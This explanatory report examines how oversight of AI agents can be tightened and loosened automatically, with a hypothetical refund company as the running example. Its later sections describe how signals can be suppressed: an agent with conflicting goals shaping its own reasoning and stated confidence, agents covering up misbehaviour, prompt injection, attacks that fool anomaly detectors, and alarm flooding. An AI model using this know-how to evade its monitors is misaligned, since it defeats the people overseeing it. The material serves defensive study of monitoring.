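The method doesn't suit rare catastrophes. If one action in a million would erase the whole customer database, the controller gets no warning until it happens. With a 5% target, the loss then raises $\lambda$ by 0.285, and 19 safe actions bring it back to where it was. At 10,000 actions a day, that takes less than three minutes. Overman and Bayati accept this limitation and recommend combining their method with monitoring of individual actions.

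The controller also depends on prompt, accurate feedback. In both main tests, it learned the loss after every step. If each loss becomes known only after $D$ further steps, the bound rises by $D/(t+1)$. If a company learns of each loss a day late, after another 10,000 actions, the delay adds 10 percentage points to the bound after ten days and one point after 100. Random mistakes in judging losses largely average out, but consistent ones don't. For instance, if the staff judging losses don't know about a new rule, the controller would loosen oversight while the agent does harm.

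A novelty trigger can tighten oversight before the first loss, but on weaker evidence, since most unusual cases are harmless. It is therefore better for irreversible actions, while harm-driven control is better for frequent, small errors that people discover quickly.

### Using both

A company can let a novelty alarm raise $\lambda$ immediately and let the results bring it down again. The bound still holds as long as the alarm doesn't push $\lambda$ above $\bar\lambda$. This is because the alarm raises $\lambda$ without a loss having occurred, so the total loss consistent with any later value of $\lambda$ can only be smaller.

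However, loosening oversight again would need its own rule. With a 5% target, an alarm that raises $\lambda$ from 0 to 1.2 wears off after 80 safe actions, or about 12 minutes at the refund company if it could judge every action immediately. Marín and Chaudhary's Autopilot, by contrast, never loosens its thresholds. A middle option is to keep oversight tight for a holding time, then require a set number of successful reviews before loosening it.

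Another combination ranks cases by the signal and sets the threshold using the errors people find. Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents*, apply it to deciding when an agent should ask for help. They want the agent to ask as rarely as possible while limiting the missed-support error, the share of cases in which help would have improved the result but the agent acted alone. They prove that the best policy is to ask whenever the chance that help would improve the result exceeds a threshold.

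Nobody knows that chance exactly, so their algorithm uses a score instead. It always asks for help when the score is above the threshold and asks at random in a small share of the other cases. The random requests are essential because an agent that acts alone never finds out whether help would have mattered. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) describes the same gap in feedback for language models that pass questions to experts.

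Kiyani and colleagues tested the algorithm with three language models on medical diagnosis, questions about tables, household planning and mathematics. They set the algorithm's target for missed-support error to the level each model had when it decided for itself when to ask for help. The algorithm asked for help less often than the model did by itself in all 12 combinations of model and task when it used a score learned from the text of the task. It sometimes asked more often when the score was the model's stated confidence.

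Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, use a similar rule for reviewing an agent's decisions. A person reviews every decision with a confidence score below a threshold $\tau_t$, and a random share $\gamma$ of the rest. The threshold then changes as follows:

$$\tau_{t+1} = \tau_t + \eta\,(1 - \pi_t - \alpha)\,\frac{e_t H_t}{\pi_t}$$

Here $\pi_t$ is the chance of a review, which is 1 below the threshold and $\gamma$ above it. $H_t$ is 1 if a review happens, $e_t$ is 1 if the decision is wrong, and $\alpha$ is the share of errors that may escape review.

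Suppose $\gamma$ is 2% and $\alpha$ is 10%. An error found in a random check raises the threshold by $44\eta$, while an error below the threshold lowers it by only $0.1\eta$. The increase is much larger because each error found in a 2% sample represents about 50 errors. Random checks at the minimum audit rate can therefore show when the threshold has become too loose, as well as find occasional errors.

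The share of errors that escape review differs from $\alpha$ by at most $(1/\eta + 1/\gamma)/n$, where $n$ is the expected number of errors so far. The score can be stated confidence, a second model's opinion or an anomaly score. A poor score leads to more reviews but doesn't weaken the guarantee. But with $\eta = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 2\%$, the refund agent would have to make 1,500 errors before the bound fell to 10 percentage points, which takes 15 days at the normal rate of 100 errors a day. The random checks alone would use up nearly all of the 200 daily reviews.

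A score that predicts failure doesn't show whether a reviewer could do better than the agent. For example, when a customer says that a worn jacket arrived that way, staff may have no more evidence than the agent does. *Calibration Is Not Control* (2026) tested this distinction, mainly on simulated household chores. Training a monitor on the results of interventions, instead of on the agent's failures, removed most of the loss from poor decisions about when to step in. Recalibrating the failure score can't do this because it still ranks the cases in the same order.

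### When corrections hide a decline

Once oversight is tight, customers see the agent's work only after staff have corrected it. The company's results may therefore look good even if the agent has become much worse. Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, calls this masking and measures it with an index:

$$M^* = \frac{\sigma_{\text{corr}}}{\sigma_{\text{raw}}}, \qquad \sigma_{\text{corr}} = \sigma_{\text{raw}} + (1 - \sigma_{\text{raw}})\,c$$

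$\sigma_{\text{raw}}$ and $\sigma_{\text{corr}}$ are the agent's success rates before and after correction, and $c$ is the share of errors that reviewers catch. An index of 1 means no masking. If an agent is right 66.7% of the time and reviewers catch 70% of its errors, 90% of the corrected results are right and the index is 1.35. Azevedo describes a reconstructed software workflow in which 90% of the corrected results were also right, but the uncorrected success rate was only 62% and the index was 1.45. Someone who saw only the corrected results could not tell the two cases apart.

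Suppose the refund company has tightened oversight after Wednesday, and staff now review every refund above $500. The agent gets 94% of these refunds right, and staff catch 90% of its errors, so 99.4% of customers get the right refund. If the company stops the reviews once 99% of refunds are right, the share of wrong refunds will rise tenfold, from 0.6% to 6%. The masking index is only 1.06 here, so comparing error rates is more informative for a fairly accurate agent.

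Release from tighter oversight must therefore depend on how the agent performs before anyone corrects its work. The refund company's rule counts corrections, and Utah's agreement with Legion measures how often physicians agree with the system's proposals. The Department of Defense standard follows the same principle by not counting batches resubmitted after a failure towards a return to normal inspection.

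Azevedo recommends recording results both before and after correction wherever one system hands work to another. In simulations, rules based only on corrected results gave agents 36% too much authority. The simulations use the same assumptions as the theory, so they show that the theory is consistent but don't measure how large the effect is in real companies.

The uncorrected success rate also determines how much review the company needs. If reviewers choose cases at random and the company wants a success rate of $p$, they must review at least this share:

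$$\frac{p - \sigma_{\text{raw}}}{(1 - \sigma_{\text{raw}})\,c}$$

If the target is 99%, the uncorrected success rate is 94% and staff catch 90% of the errors in the refunds they review, they must review 93% of the large refunds. A manager who used the corrected rate of 99.4% instead would conclude that no review was needed.

Counting corrections also has a weakness, because the count depends on how many errors the reviewers catch. If an agent gets 6% of its actions wrong and reviewers catch 90% of those errors, they correct 5.4% of its actions. If they are tired and catch only 30%, they correct 1.8%, and the agent seems to have improved. Under a release rule that allows up to six corrections in 300 reviews, this agent's chance of release rises from less than 1% to about 70%. The company can guard against this by having a second person recheck a random sample of the approved actions to estimate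 how many errors the first reviewer missed.

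## Can reviewers absorb the extra work when oversight tightens?

Reviewers usually can't absorb the extra work if tightening means more approvals, because a fast change sets off many alarms at once and people check less carefully as requests increase. They are more likely to keep up if most of the tightening restricts what the agent can do, because that leaves them fewer decisions to make.

### How many dangerous actions do people catch?

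Before it made auto mode the default in Claude Code, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused the command about 17% of the time when it appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of the time after they had answered 50 or more prompts. The automated check performed equally well no matter when the command appeared.

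Human review added almost nothing to the automated check. The check blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers blocked only six that the check allowed. Requiring approval from both would therefore have raised the share of blocked commands from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The testers worked in a test environment, where a mistake couldn't damage their own projects, so they may have been less careful than at work. Anthropic was also measuring its own product, and only on coding tasks. Its data from real use are consistent with the trial but harder to interpret. Users approve 97% of permission prompts, which is partly reasonable because most prompts concern harmless commands. They reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they don't approve everything by habit. But users may reject a plan because it is clumsy, so this figure doesn't show that they are good at spotting danger.

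People catch more problems when they see more evidence, but they take longer. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny an agent's requests. Some requests looked harmless but completed something the user had forbidden, such as sending an auditor a file the agent had built from private data.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
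|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action as well | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| The user's instructions and a full log as well | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

The difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. Half of the requests were unsafe, a far higher share than reviewers see at work. Each volunteer made only 12 decisions, so the study doesn't measure fatigue.

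Whether careful review is worth the time depends on what happens to the requests left unreviewed. Suppose a reviewer has one hour and 220 requests, ten of them unsafe. At the study's median times, the reviewer could check all 220 using short descriptions and would catch four or five of the unsafe ones. Using the organised evidence, the reviewer would check about half and catch three or four. Quick review does slightly better if the remaining requests go through unchecked, but careful review is much safer if they wait, because it approves about one unsafe request instead of five or six.

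### A reviewer who gets tired

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models how sending more actions to a reviewer can make oversight worse. After $\ell$ requests, the reviewer's chance of catching a dangerous action is

$$r(\ell) = \max\big(r_{\min},\; 1 - 0.02 \cdot \max(0,\, \ell - C)\big)$$

$C$ is the number of requests the reviewer can handle before tiring, and $r_{\min}$ is 0.2. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches everything in the first 25 requests. The chance of catching a problem then falls by two percentage points with each request, reaching 60% after 45 requests and 20% after 65, where it stays.

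Turan applied this model to 125 actions by a coding agent, of which 83 were risky enough to need approval or a block. A program scored each action for risk and escalated those above a threshold to the reviewer. A dangerous action could get through if the program allowed it or the tired reviewer approved it.

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if the reviewer sees everything |
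|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

If the reviewer has a capacity of 25 and every action is escalated, the reviewer checks the last 60 actions with only a 20% chance of catching a dangerous one. The share of dangerous actions that get through falls by 15 percentage points when fewer actions are escalated, and by another 20 when capacity is doubled to 50.

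Turan ran a simulation and assumed the fatigue curve instead of fitting it to real reviewers. The finding that full escalation is worse follows from that assumption. The modelled reviewer also never recovers, even after a break.

Anthropic's trial is the closest thing to a human test of the curve. Detection fell as the number of earlier prompts rose, as the curve predicts, although some of the fall could reflect differences between testers if careless ones got through prompts faster. But detection started lower than the curve assumes, with testers catching about 17% early on, compared with 20% for Turan's reviewer when exhausted. Careful selection would still help. If people catch 17% when fresh and 5% when tired, a reviewer who sees only a few dozen chosen actions will catch more dangerous ones than a reviewer who sees thousands, provided the chosen actions include at least 30% of the dangerous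 ones.

Reviewing fewer requests doesn't always make people stricter. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. People who decided on all 18 approved 40% of those seven. When a model filtered the requests and people saw only ten, they approved 46%. Eighteen requests may be too few to tire anyone, so the study doesn't refute the fatigue model, but it suggests that cutting the number of requests isn't enough.

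People can also respond to extra approval requests by switching them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging users' files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them, and in 80 of those the user had let the agent act without asking. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed. If a trigger multiplies the requests and users can turn them off, oversight may end up looser than it was before the trigger fired.

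Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. They found that scrutiny varies with time pressure. They also warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the approvals may only reflect fatigue.

### When every alarm has the same cause

Fast change is hardest for reviewers because the requests arrive together. A power cut in San Francisco on December 20, 2025 showed how this can happen. Nearly a third of the city lost electricity, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go, and they wait for the answer.

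In a filing to California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) reports that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. For the first few hours they had no notable trouble. At about 5 p.m. requests rose well above normal, answers slowed, and some cars waited at dark intersections. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. Over the 11 hours, its cars made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in the area, though some of these had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

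San Francisco's county transportation authority counts at least 63 cases in which someone had to retrieve a car manually. Waymo's cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters responding to two fires.

One car can safely wait for a person on a quiet street, but many cars waiting at once block the street, and the congestion can leave even more cars needing help. Guarantees such as Overman and Bayati's assume that the fallback does no harm, but waiting became harmful when too many cars did it together.

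Staffing for ordinary demand offers little protection against such a surge. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Waymo has about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide for some 3,000 cars. If each car needed 20 seconds of help once an hour, about 17 assistants would be busy at any moment and 53 would be free. If 800 cars in one city began to need that help every three minutes, those cars alone would keep 89 assistants busy.

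Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company set its confirmation rules during early deployment and is now adjusting them to the size of its fleet. It has made two changes that matter for automatic tightening. A sudden rise in requests about dark signals now alerts staff, so they can respond sooner. Waymo can also mark an area as having a blackout, which gives the cars more context, so they ask less often.

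The alert is a novelty trigger for the whole fleet, but marking the blackout area loosens oversight, because it reduces the number of human checks when conditions are unusual. That could still be the safer design, since the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day and one explanation of what has changed can replace thousands of separate questions. It is hard to judge how much protection the lost checks provided, because neither Waymo nor the six other companies that answered a senator's inquiry disclosed how often their remote assistants step in.

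Requests with a shared cause also need to be handled together. Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford's law school, points out that some of the stalled cars were blocking others, so clearing the streets could mean moving particular cars first. Remote assistants can't easily do that if the system treats each car as a separate case. Waymo has since created a system for prioritising problems, according to SFCTA.

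#### The refund company's queue

The refund company has the same problem on a smaller scale. Suppose its staff can carefully review 200 requests a day, and that refunds above $500 and changes of bank details rise from the usual 150 a day to 600 after the supplier fails on Monday.

| What staff would have to review | Actions a day | Days of work this creates |
|---|---|---|
| Risky actions on an ordinary day | 150 | 0.75 |
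| Risky actions after the supplier fails | 600 | 3 |
| Anomaly flags at a 5% false alarm rate | About 500 | 2.5 |
| Anomaly flags at a 30% false alarm rate | About 3,000 | 15 |
| Every action | 10,000 | 50 |

If 600 actions a day need approval and staff can review 200, the backlog grows by 400 a day. After five days, 2,000 actions are waiting, and a new customer faces a ten-day wait. Because dangerous actions are rare, most of the anomaly flags would be false. Staff would also have no time for the random checks that would reveal Wednesday's wrong refunds.

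The staff are also new to the situation. Passi and Singh argue that oversight needs knowledge of the system, a clear enough view of what it does, control over its behaviour, and intervention in time. Approval prompts give the refund staff control and some view of the agent's actions. But on Wednesday the staff may not know the store-credit rule, and on Friday they may not know that a blank field now deletes data.

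Even an unhurried reviewer can give the wrong answer. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a Waymo car that stopped for a school bus in Austin, Texas, on January 12, 2026. The car sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. There was no crash, but the human answer made the outcome worse, because the car had correctly stopped and sent the query.

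### Tightening without more reviews

A company can limit the damage from an agent without asking people to review more of its actions. The main methods save reviewers' attention in different ways, and each has drawbacks.

| Method | At the refund company | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Remove permissions | The agent can't edit accounts until engineers have tested the new tool | Customers who need an edit have to wait |
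| Delay irreversible actions | Refunds leave the bank two days after the agent approves them | Every customer waits two days, including those whose refund is correct |
| Cap spending | The agent can pay the failed supplier's customers at most $10,000 a day | Correct refunds stop too once the agent reaches the cap |
| Batch cases | Staff make one decision for 50 similar requests | One wrong decision affects 50 customers |
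| Review plans instead of steps | Staff approve how the agent will handle a kind of request | The agent may depart from the plan, and the plan doesn't reveal a faulty tool |
| Add an automated reviewer | A second model checks every action | It needs computing time and may not know about the change either |

Waymo used the strongest restriction twice in November 2026. It suspended its Bay Area service on November 18 because of heavy rain and flooding (CBS News, *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding*, 2026). Five days later it stopped all service in San Francisco before the next storms arrived (Barmann, *Monday Morning Headlines*, 2026). Stopping early works best for changes that someone can forecast. It meant that remote assistants didn't have to answer many questions from cars in deep water, but Waymo couldn't sell rides and passengers had to travel another way.

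Delaying when actions take effect gives staff time to respond to slow signals. Staff discover Wednesday's 500 wrong refunds only on Thursday. If refunds leave the bank immediately, the company has already lost $30,000, assuming an average refund of $60. With a two-day delay, it can cancel all 500. Similarly, the account tool can protect customers' records by hiding deleted entries for a week before erasing them. A delay helps only if someone finds the error before it ends.

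Removing a permission is harder when the tools are new, because software has to recognise what each tool can do. Yan tested a language model that sorts tools by consequence, such as spending money or deleting something. In a simulation where the user had forbidden one kind of action, the model failed to stop 14% of the tools in the forbidden category and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Yan deliberately included ambiguous tools, so the error rates may be lower for ordinary ones.

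The people in charge also have to be willing to set firm limits. In another part of Yan's study, 35 people wrote their own rules for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules, so most decisions came back to them one at a time. They then approved 67% of the overreaching actions they saw. This sample leaves out actions that a "never" rule had already blocked, so it overrepresents permissive people. Still, a company that wants to save its reviewers' attention should decide before an alarm goes off which actions the agent will no longer be allowed to take.

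Salerno and colleagues suggest that letting users reject a whole approach, as well as a single action, could also save attention. If a reviewer refuses one cash refund to a customer of the failed supplier, the refusal could cover every similar refund until someone explains what the agent should do instead. This carries the same danger as batching, since one mistaken refusal then blocks many correct refunds.

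### Can an automated reviewer cope with the change?

An automated reviewer doesn't get tired, so it is the obvious replacement for people when the number of actions needing review jumps from 200 to 3,000. Hossain and colleagues built one that tracks where each piece of data came from. It detected 89% of 120 forbidden actions, and when it could block actions, it cut the share of successful attacks from 43% to 5% for one agent. The tests used new examples from the same kinds of work, such as email and purchasing, so they measured detection in a stable world.

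Some evidence suggests that an automated reviewer can handle unfamiliar attacks. When Apollo Research retested Anthropic's improved classifier on attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the classifier caught about half of those the old version had missed and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Anthropic improved the classifier mainly by giving it more information about its environment, such as whether a code repository was public. This shows how much the classifier depends on an accurate description of its environment, which someone has to update when the environment changes.

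At the refund company, a reviewer model without the new store credit rule will approve the agent's wrong refunds because it uses the same outdated rule. It adds no independent check on these errors, however many actions it reviews. But an automated reviewer is easier to update than a team of people. The company can add the new rule to its instructions once, and it will apply to the next action, while staff may take days to learn the rule and may remember it differently.

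The company can measure how reliable the automated reviewer is by having people check a random sample of the actions it approved. If they find far more errors than usual, the reviewer has become unreliable, and the company should restrict the agent until it finds out why. Using 200 careful reviews for this sample is better than using them to check a fifteenth of the day's anomaly flags.

A good automated reviewer can also lose its value if people have the final say on everything it flags. The model in Yan's study sent all seven overreaching actions to a person, and people then approved almost half of them. Blocking every flagged action would have stopped all seven, but also three actions that the task required. In auto mode, Anthropic's classifier refuses some actions, such as sending secrets outside the organisation, regardless of what the user approves. But Anthropic still recommends that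 users review Claude's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems.

### Reviewers who are out of practice

When oversight tightens automatically, the extra work falls to people who usually have little close reviewing to do. Mitchell and colleagues connect this to what Lisanne Bainbridge called an "irony of automation" in 1983. As an automated system does more, its operators practise less, so they are least prepared when it fails and they have to take over. The abilities at risk include staying alert, noticing abnormal patterns and understanding the task well enough to judge someone else's work.

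Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which programmers supervising coding agents become less familiar with the code they have to review and assume that an agent will do exactly what its plan describes. They also warn of a feedback loop in which tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, and agents trained on those approvals may learn to write smooth summaries that discourage close reading.

Their paper is an argument based on earlier research, much of it about other uses of automation, and they call for more measurement of how these skills decline. They consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent asks for permission to act in the middle of a long plan. This difference is a good reason to expect slower adaptation, but it doesn't show that reviewers can't learn.

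The refund company's staff show how reviewers can lose skill even when they work regularly. At level 1, they review 200 actions a day and find about two errors, so they get very little practice at finding mistakes. When the supplier fails, they have to judge cases that are new to both them and the agent.

Mitchell and colleagues list remedies for the companies that build agents and those that use them:

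- Reviewers record their own decision before they see the agent's.
- The company plants known errors in the agent's work. A reviewer who misses them takes a break, changes task or gets more training.
- Staff regularly do the underlying work without AI.
- Staff rotate between tasks, and several people share long or high-stakes reviews.
- The company stops rewarding reviewers for speed, and doesn't let people review work they would benefit from approving.

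Most of these use up reviewer capacity. If the refund company plants ten errors a day, it gives up 5% of its reviews. If staff have caught 45 of the 50 planted errors after five days, their true detection rate is probably between about 80% and 97%. The company can use that estimate to correct the error count in its release rule. But the planted errors must reflect current conditions, because a set written before Wednesday would test whether staff can enforce the old refund rule.

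Working without AI takes staff more time, but it keeps them in practice and produces independent answers for measuring the agent's error rate. For example, they could decide 20 requests a day from the customer's message and the current rules, without seeing what the agent proposed.

Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring reviewers has other drawbacks. Software that tracks how long people spend on each case is workplace surveillance, and managers could use the data to judge performance. Reviewers who know they are being timed may leave a case open longer without reading it.

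## Can an adversary suppress the signals?

An adversary can suppress many of the signals described so far, because they measure messages, actions or statements that the adversary can shape. Random audits are much harder to suppress, as are triggers tied to recorded facts, such as the arrival of a new tool.

### Three kinds of adversary

Outsiders influence the agent's inputs. At the refund company, an outsider might be a customer who lies about a missing parcel, or someone who hides instructions in a document the agent will read (prompt injection). Outsiders usually know little about the detectors, but they can see whether a request succeeded.

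Data poisoners change what a detector treats as normal by shaping the examples it learns from. A poisoner could be an employee who labels cases, a supplier of training data, or a customer whose requests are included in the reference-period data.

The third kind of adversary is the agent itself. Its training may have given it goals that conflict with the company's, or a prompt injection may have taken it over. It writes its own reasoning, states its own confidence and chooses its own actions.

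| Signal | Can an outsider influence it? | Can a data poisoner? | Can the agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift in customers' requests | Yes, by sending requests | Yes, by changing the reference period | Indirectly, if its behaviour changes what customers ask for |
| Anomaly score of a message | Yes, by choosing the wording | Yes | No |
| Anomaly score of a trajectory | Indirectly, through what the agent reads | Yes | Yes, because it produces the steps |
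| Stated confidence | Indirectly | Yes, if the company recalibrates it on past results | Yes, directly |
| Internal activity | Indirectly | Yes, through the examples that train a probe | Possibly, but less directly than its text |
| Account entries deleted each hour | Only by getting the agent to delete more or fewer | Yes, by changing the normal level | Only through its edits, if it can't alter the counter |
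| Errors found in random audits | Only by making bad work look good | Yes, by supplying wrong labels | Only by making bad work look good |
| Log of new models, tools and permissions | No | Only by leaving a change out | No, if it can't edit the log |

An agent's own signals deserve the least trust when the agent is the suspected adversary. In pre-deployment tests, the UK's AI Security Institute found that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). The OpenAI study *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) predicts that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they grow more capable.

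Today's agents still leave plenty of evidence. In *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, Rein (2026) reports that recent incidents left many traces in reasoning and logs. Rein recommends that companies treat whatever a suspect agent writes as untrusted input, and protect the systems that record it as carefully as any other critical security system.

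### Harm that looks like ordinary work

A novelty score can't reliably flag harm that resembles ordinary work. Garov and Chaudhuri start from an earlier result that error-free detection is impossible in general when familiar and unfamiliar cases overlap. A standard inequality shows how quickly performance falls as the overlap grows. If $P$ describes what a monitor records during ordinary work and $Q$ what it records during harmful work, then for any detector,

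$$\text{detection rate} \le \text{false alarm rate} + d(P, Q)$$

Here $d$ is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ assign to the same set of observations. It is 0 when the two are identical and 1 when they never overlap. Suppose the refund company's monitor records only the size of each refund, and fraudulent refunds are so similar in size to honest ones that $d$ is 0.1. With a false alarm rate of 5%, no detector can catch more than 15% of the fraud. If the sizes match exactly, the limit is 5%, which is what checking 5% of refunds at random would catch on average.

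The limit depends on what the monitor records. A fraudulent refund may be an ordinary size even though the courier's records show that the parcel arrived. Adding those records can raise $d$ a great deal, but a better formula for refund sizes can't raise it. The best measurements to add are ones the adversary can't easily make look ordinary, such as a courier's records or the effect of an edit.

#### How much does looking ordinary restrict an adversary?

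Defenders of novelty signals can reply that an adversary who has to look ordinary can do much less damage. A fraudster would have to claim refunds of the usual size at the usual pace. If that means 20 refunds a day at $60 each, the company loses $1,200 a day, and the fraud has to continue for weeks before the loss is large. That gives auditors and unhappy customers many chances to expose it.

This restriction helps a lot when harm grows with the size, speed or number of actions and the company can absorb small losses, but it helps little when one routine action can do permanent damage. For example, the refund agent edits accounts all day, and a single ordinary-looking edit can erase the only copy of a customer's records.

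The restriction also depends on how varied the agent's normal work is. An agent that only issues refunds has little room to do harm without standing out, but one that also sends emails, edits accounts and runs code has far more. Removing permissions the agent rarely needs therefore makes the remaining signals more useful and reduces the damage it can do directly.

### How well do hardened detectors hold up?

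Researchers have mainly used images to test whether novelty detectors can be deliberately manipulated. They make small changes to an image and check whether the detector still separates familiar images from unfamiliar ones. *Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings* (Mirzaei and Mathis, 2024) tested nine detectors this way on 15 pairs of image collections. One was AROS, the paper's own detector, which was trained to give nearly the same result for an image before and after a small change. The table shows six of these detectors.

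| Detector | Designed to resist manipulation? | Average AUROC on unaltered images | Average AUROC on manipulated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| DHM | No | 0.93 | 0.02 |
| ATOM | Yes | 0.91 | 0.06 |
| ALOE | Yes | 0.81 | 0.26 |
| ATD | Yes | 0.82 | 0.37 |
| RODEO | Yes | 0.82 | 0.44 |
| AROS | Yes | 0.82 | 0.74 |

Every detector except AROS did worse than guessing on manipulated images. A score of 0.02 means the detector almost always rated unfamiliar images as more familiar than familiar ones.

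Mahalanobis distance and softmax probability, the two anomaly scores that companies can most easily add to an existing model, failed in the same way. On one pair of collections, manipulation cut Mahalanobis distance's AUROC from 0.89 to 0.04 and softmax probability's from 0.88 to 0.

AROS is much harder to manipulate than DHM, but less accurate when no one is attacking it. Given a random familiar image and a random unfamiliar one, it ranks them in the wrong order 18% of the time, compared with 7% for DHM. AROS could therefore be the worse choice for a company that faces accidents far more often than attacks.

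Defences don't always reduce performance on unaltered data as much. In *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025), manipulating images reduced an anomaly detector's AUROC from above 0.75 to between 0.21 and 0.34. A defence recovered part of the loss, and recovered more when the detector had a larger set of normal images for comparison. It lowered the AUROC on unaltered images by no more than about 0.03 on any of the three datasets.

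#### A defence in both directions

An adversary can make an unfamiliar input look ordinary, or make an ordinary input look unfamiliar and cause a false alarm. Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, found that some earlier detectors resisted one of these attacks but remained vulnerable to the other. Their detector, ROSS, is meant to resist both.

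ROSS adds random noise to an input several times and computes a familiarity score for each noisy copy. It then uses the median score $m$ and the typical spread $s$ of the scores around it:

$$S = \min(c, m) + \max(0,\, m - c)\left(1 + \frac{\lambda}{s}\right)$$

The cutoff $c$ is a value that 95% of familiar inputs exceed, and $\lambda$ sets how much stability counts. Suppose two inputs both have a median of 0.70, with $c = 0.60$ and $\lambda = 0.02$. The first input's scores barely vary ($s = 0.01$), so its final score is 0.90, while the second input's scores vary more ($s = 0.10$), so its final score is 0.72. The formula can separate inputs with the same median, which is useful because unfamiliar inputs tend to have less stable scores.

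On manipulated images, ROSS beat earlier methods by up to 0.40 in AUROC. More noise made it harder to manipulate but less accurate on unaltered images, the same kind of tradeoff as with AROS.

#### What does a certificate prove?

A detector can look safer in tests than it is, because a stronger attack may exist. Mirzaei and Mathis report lower scores for some rival detectors than the original papers did, partly because they used stronger attacks. *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020) warns that its own tests may overestimate how robust some detectors are, despite the hard work that went into the attacks.

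A certified detector comes with a proof that an adversary who changes the input by less than a stated amount cannot push the detector's score past a certain limit. *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2023) combines such proofs with a model that removes noise from images, and reports that accuracy on unaltered images stays high. The proofs are statistical, with a failure probability of 0.1%.

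However, a certificate covers only the kind of change named in the proof. When the 2020 paper measured the size of changes in a different way, an earlier method no longer guaranteed anything. This matters for the refund company because a fraudster isn't limited to small changes and can rewrite a whole message, provided it still asks for the refund. So although the image results show that high accuracy on ordinary tests is weak evidence of resistance to manipulation, they don't predict how well a text detector would do.

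### Attacks on a working safeguard

The best figures for a deployed coding agent come from the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode, which judges whether an action is dangerous, not whether it is unusual. The classifier missed 12% of Apollo Research's artificial attacks, which covered data theft, threats to safety and a broader range of failures. After Anthropic strengthened it, it missed 7%. Anthropic cautions that the attacks were more malicious than anything its model would do unprompted, so 7% is not the miss rate in normal use.

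A low miss rate protects less against an adversary who can keep trying. If attempts succeed independently, the chance that at least one of ten gets through is 72% with a miss rate of 12%, and 52% with a miss rate of 7%. Stopping the agent after three blocked attempts lowers those chances to 32% and 20%, so counting blocks is a useful defence as well as a signal. When the blocks suggest an attack, stopping the agent completely is safer than returning to manual approval, as Claude Code does, because the people in Anthropic's trial missed most dangerous commands.

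The evidence on outside attackers comes from a prompt injection test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 scenarios ten times each. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 19.0% of attacks succeeded when nothing checked the agent's actions, compared with 5.8% when OpenAI's automated reviewer did. No attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models without extra safeguards, so the test provides little evidence of how much auto mode's classifier added. The attacks were also designed against an older Claude model, and an adversary who adapted them to the newer systems might do better.

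### When alarms become the weapon

An adversary can also defeat a trigger by setting it off until people stop taking it seriously. The refund company's anomaly detector flags nine dangerous actions a day, and with a false alarm rate of 5%, staff find three or four of them in their 200 daily reviews. If an outsider sends 1,000 harmless but peculiar requests and the detector flags them all, staff find only about one of the nine. The natural reaction is to raise the detector's threshold, but it then misses dangerous actions that it used to flag.

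Random noise can have the same effect without an adversary. When Mirzaei and Mathis added it to images, the AUROC of the eight other detectors fell from 0.76–1.00 to about 0.55–0.60 on one pair of collections, while AROS fell only from 0.88 to 0.84. At a company, the equivalent might be a fault in a web form that garbles every customer's message for a day.

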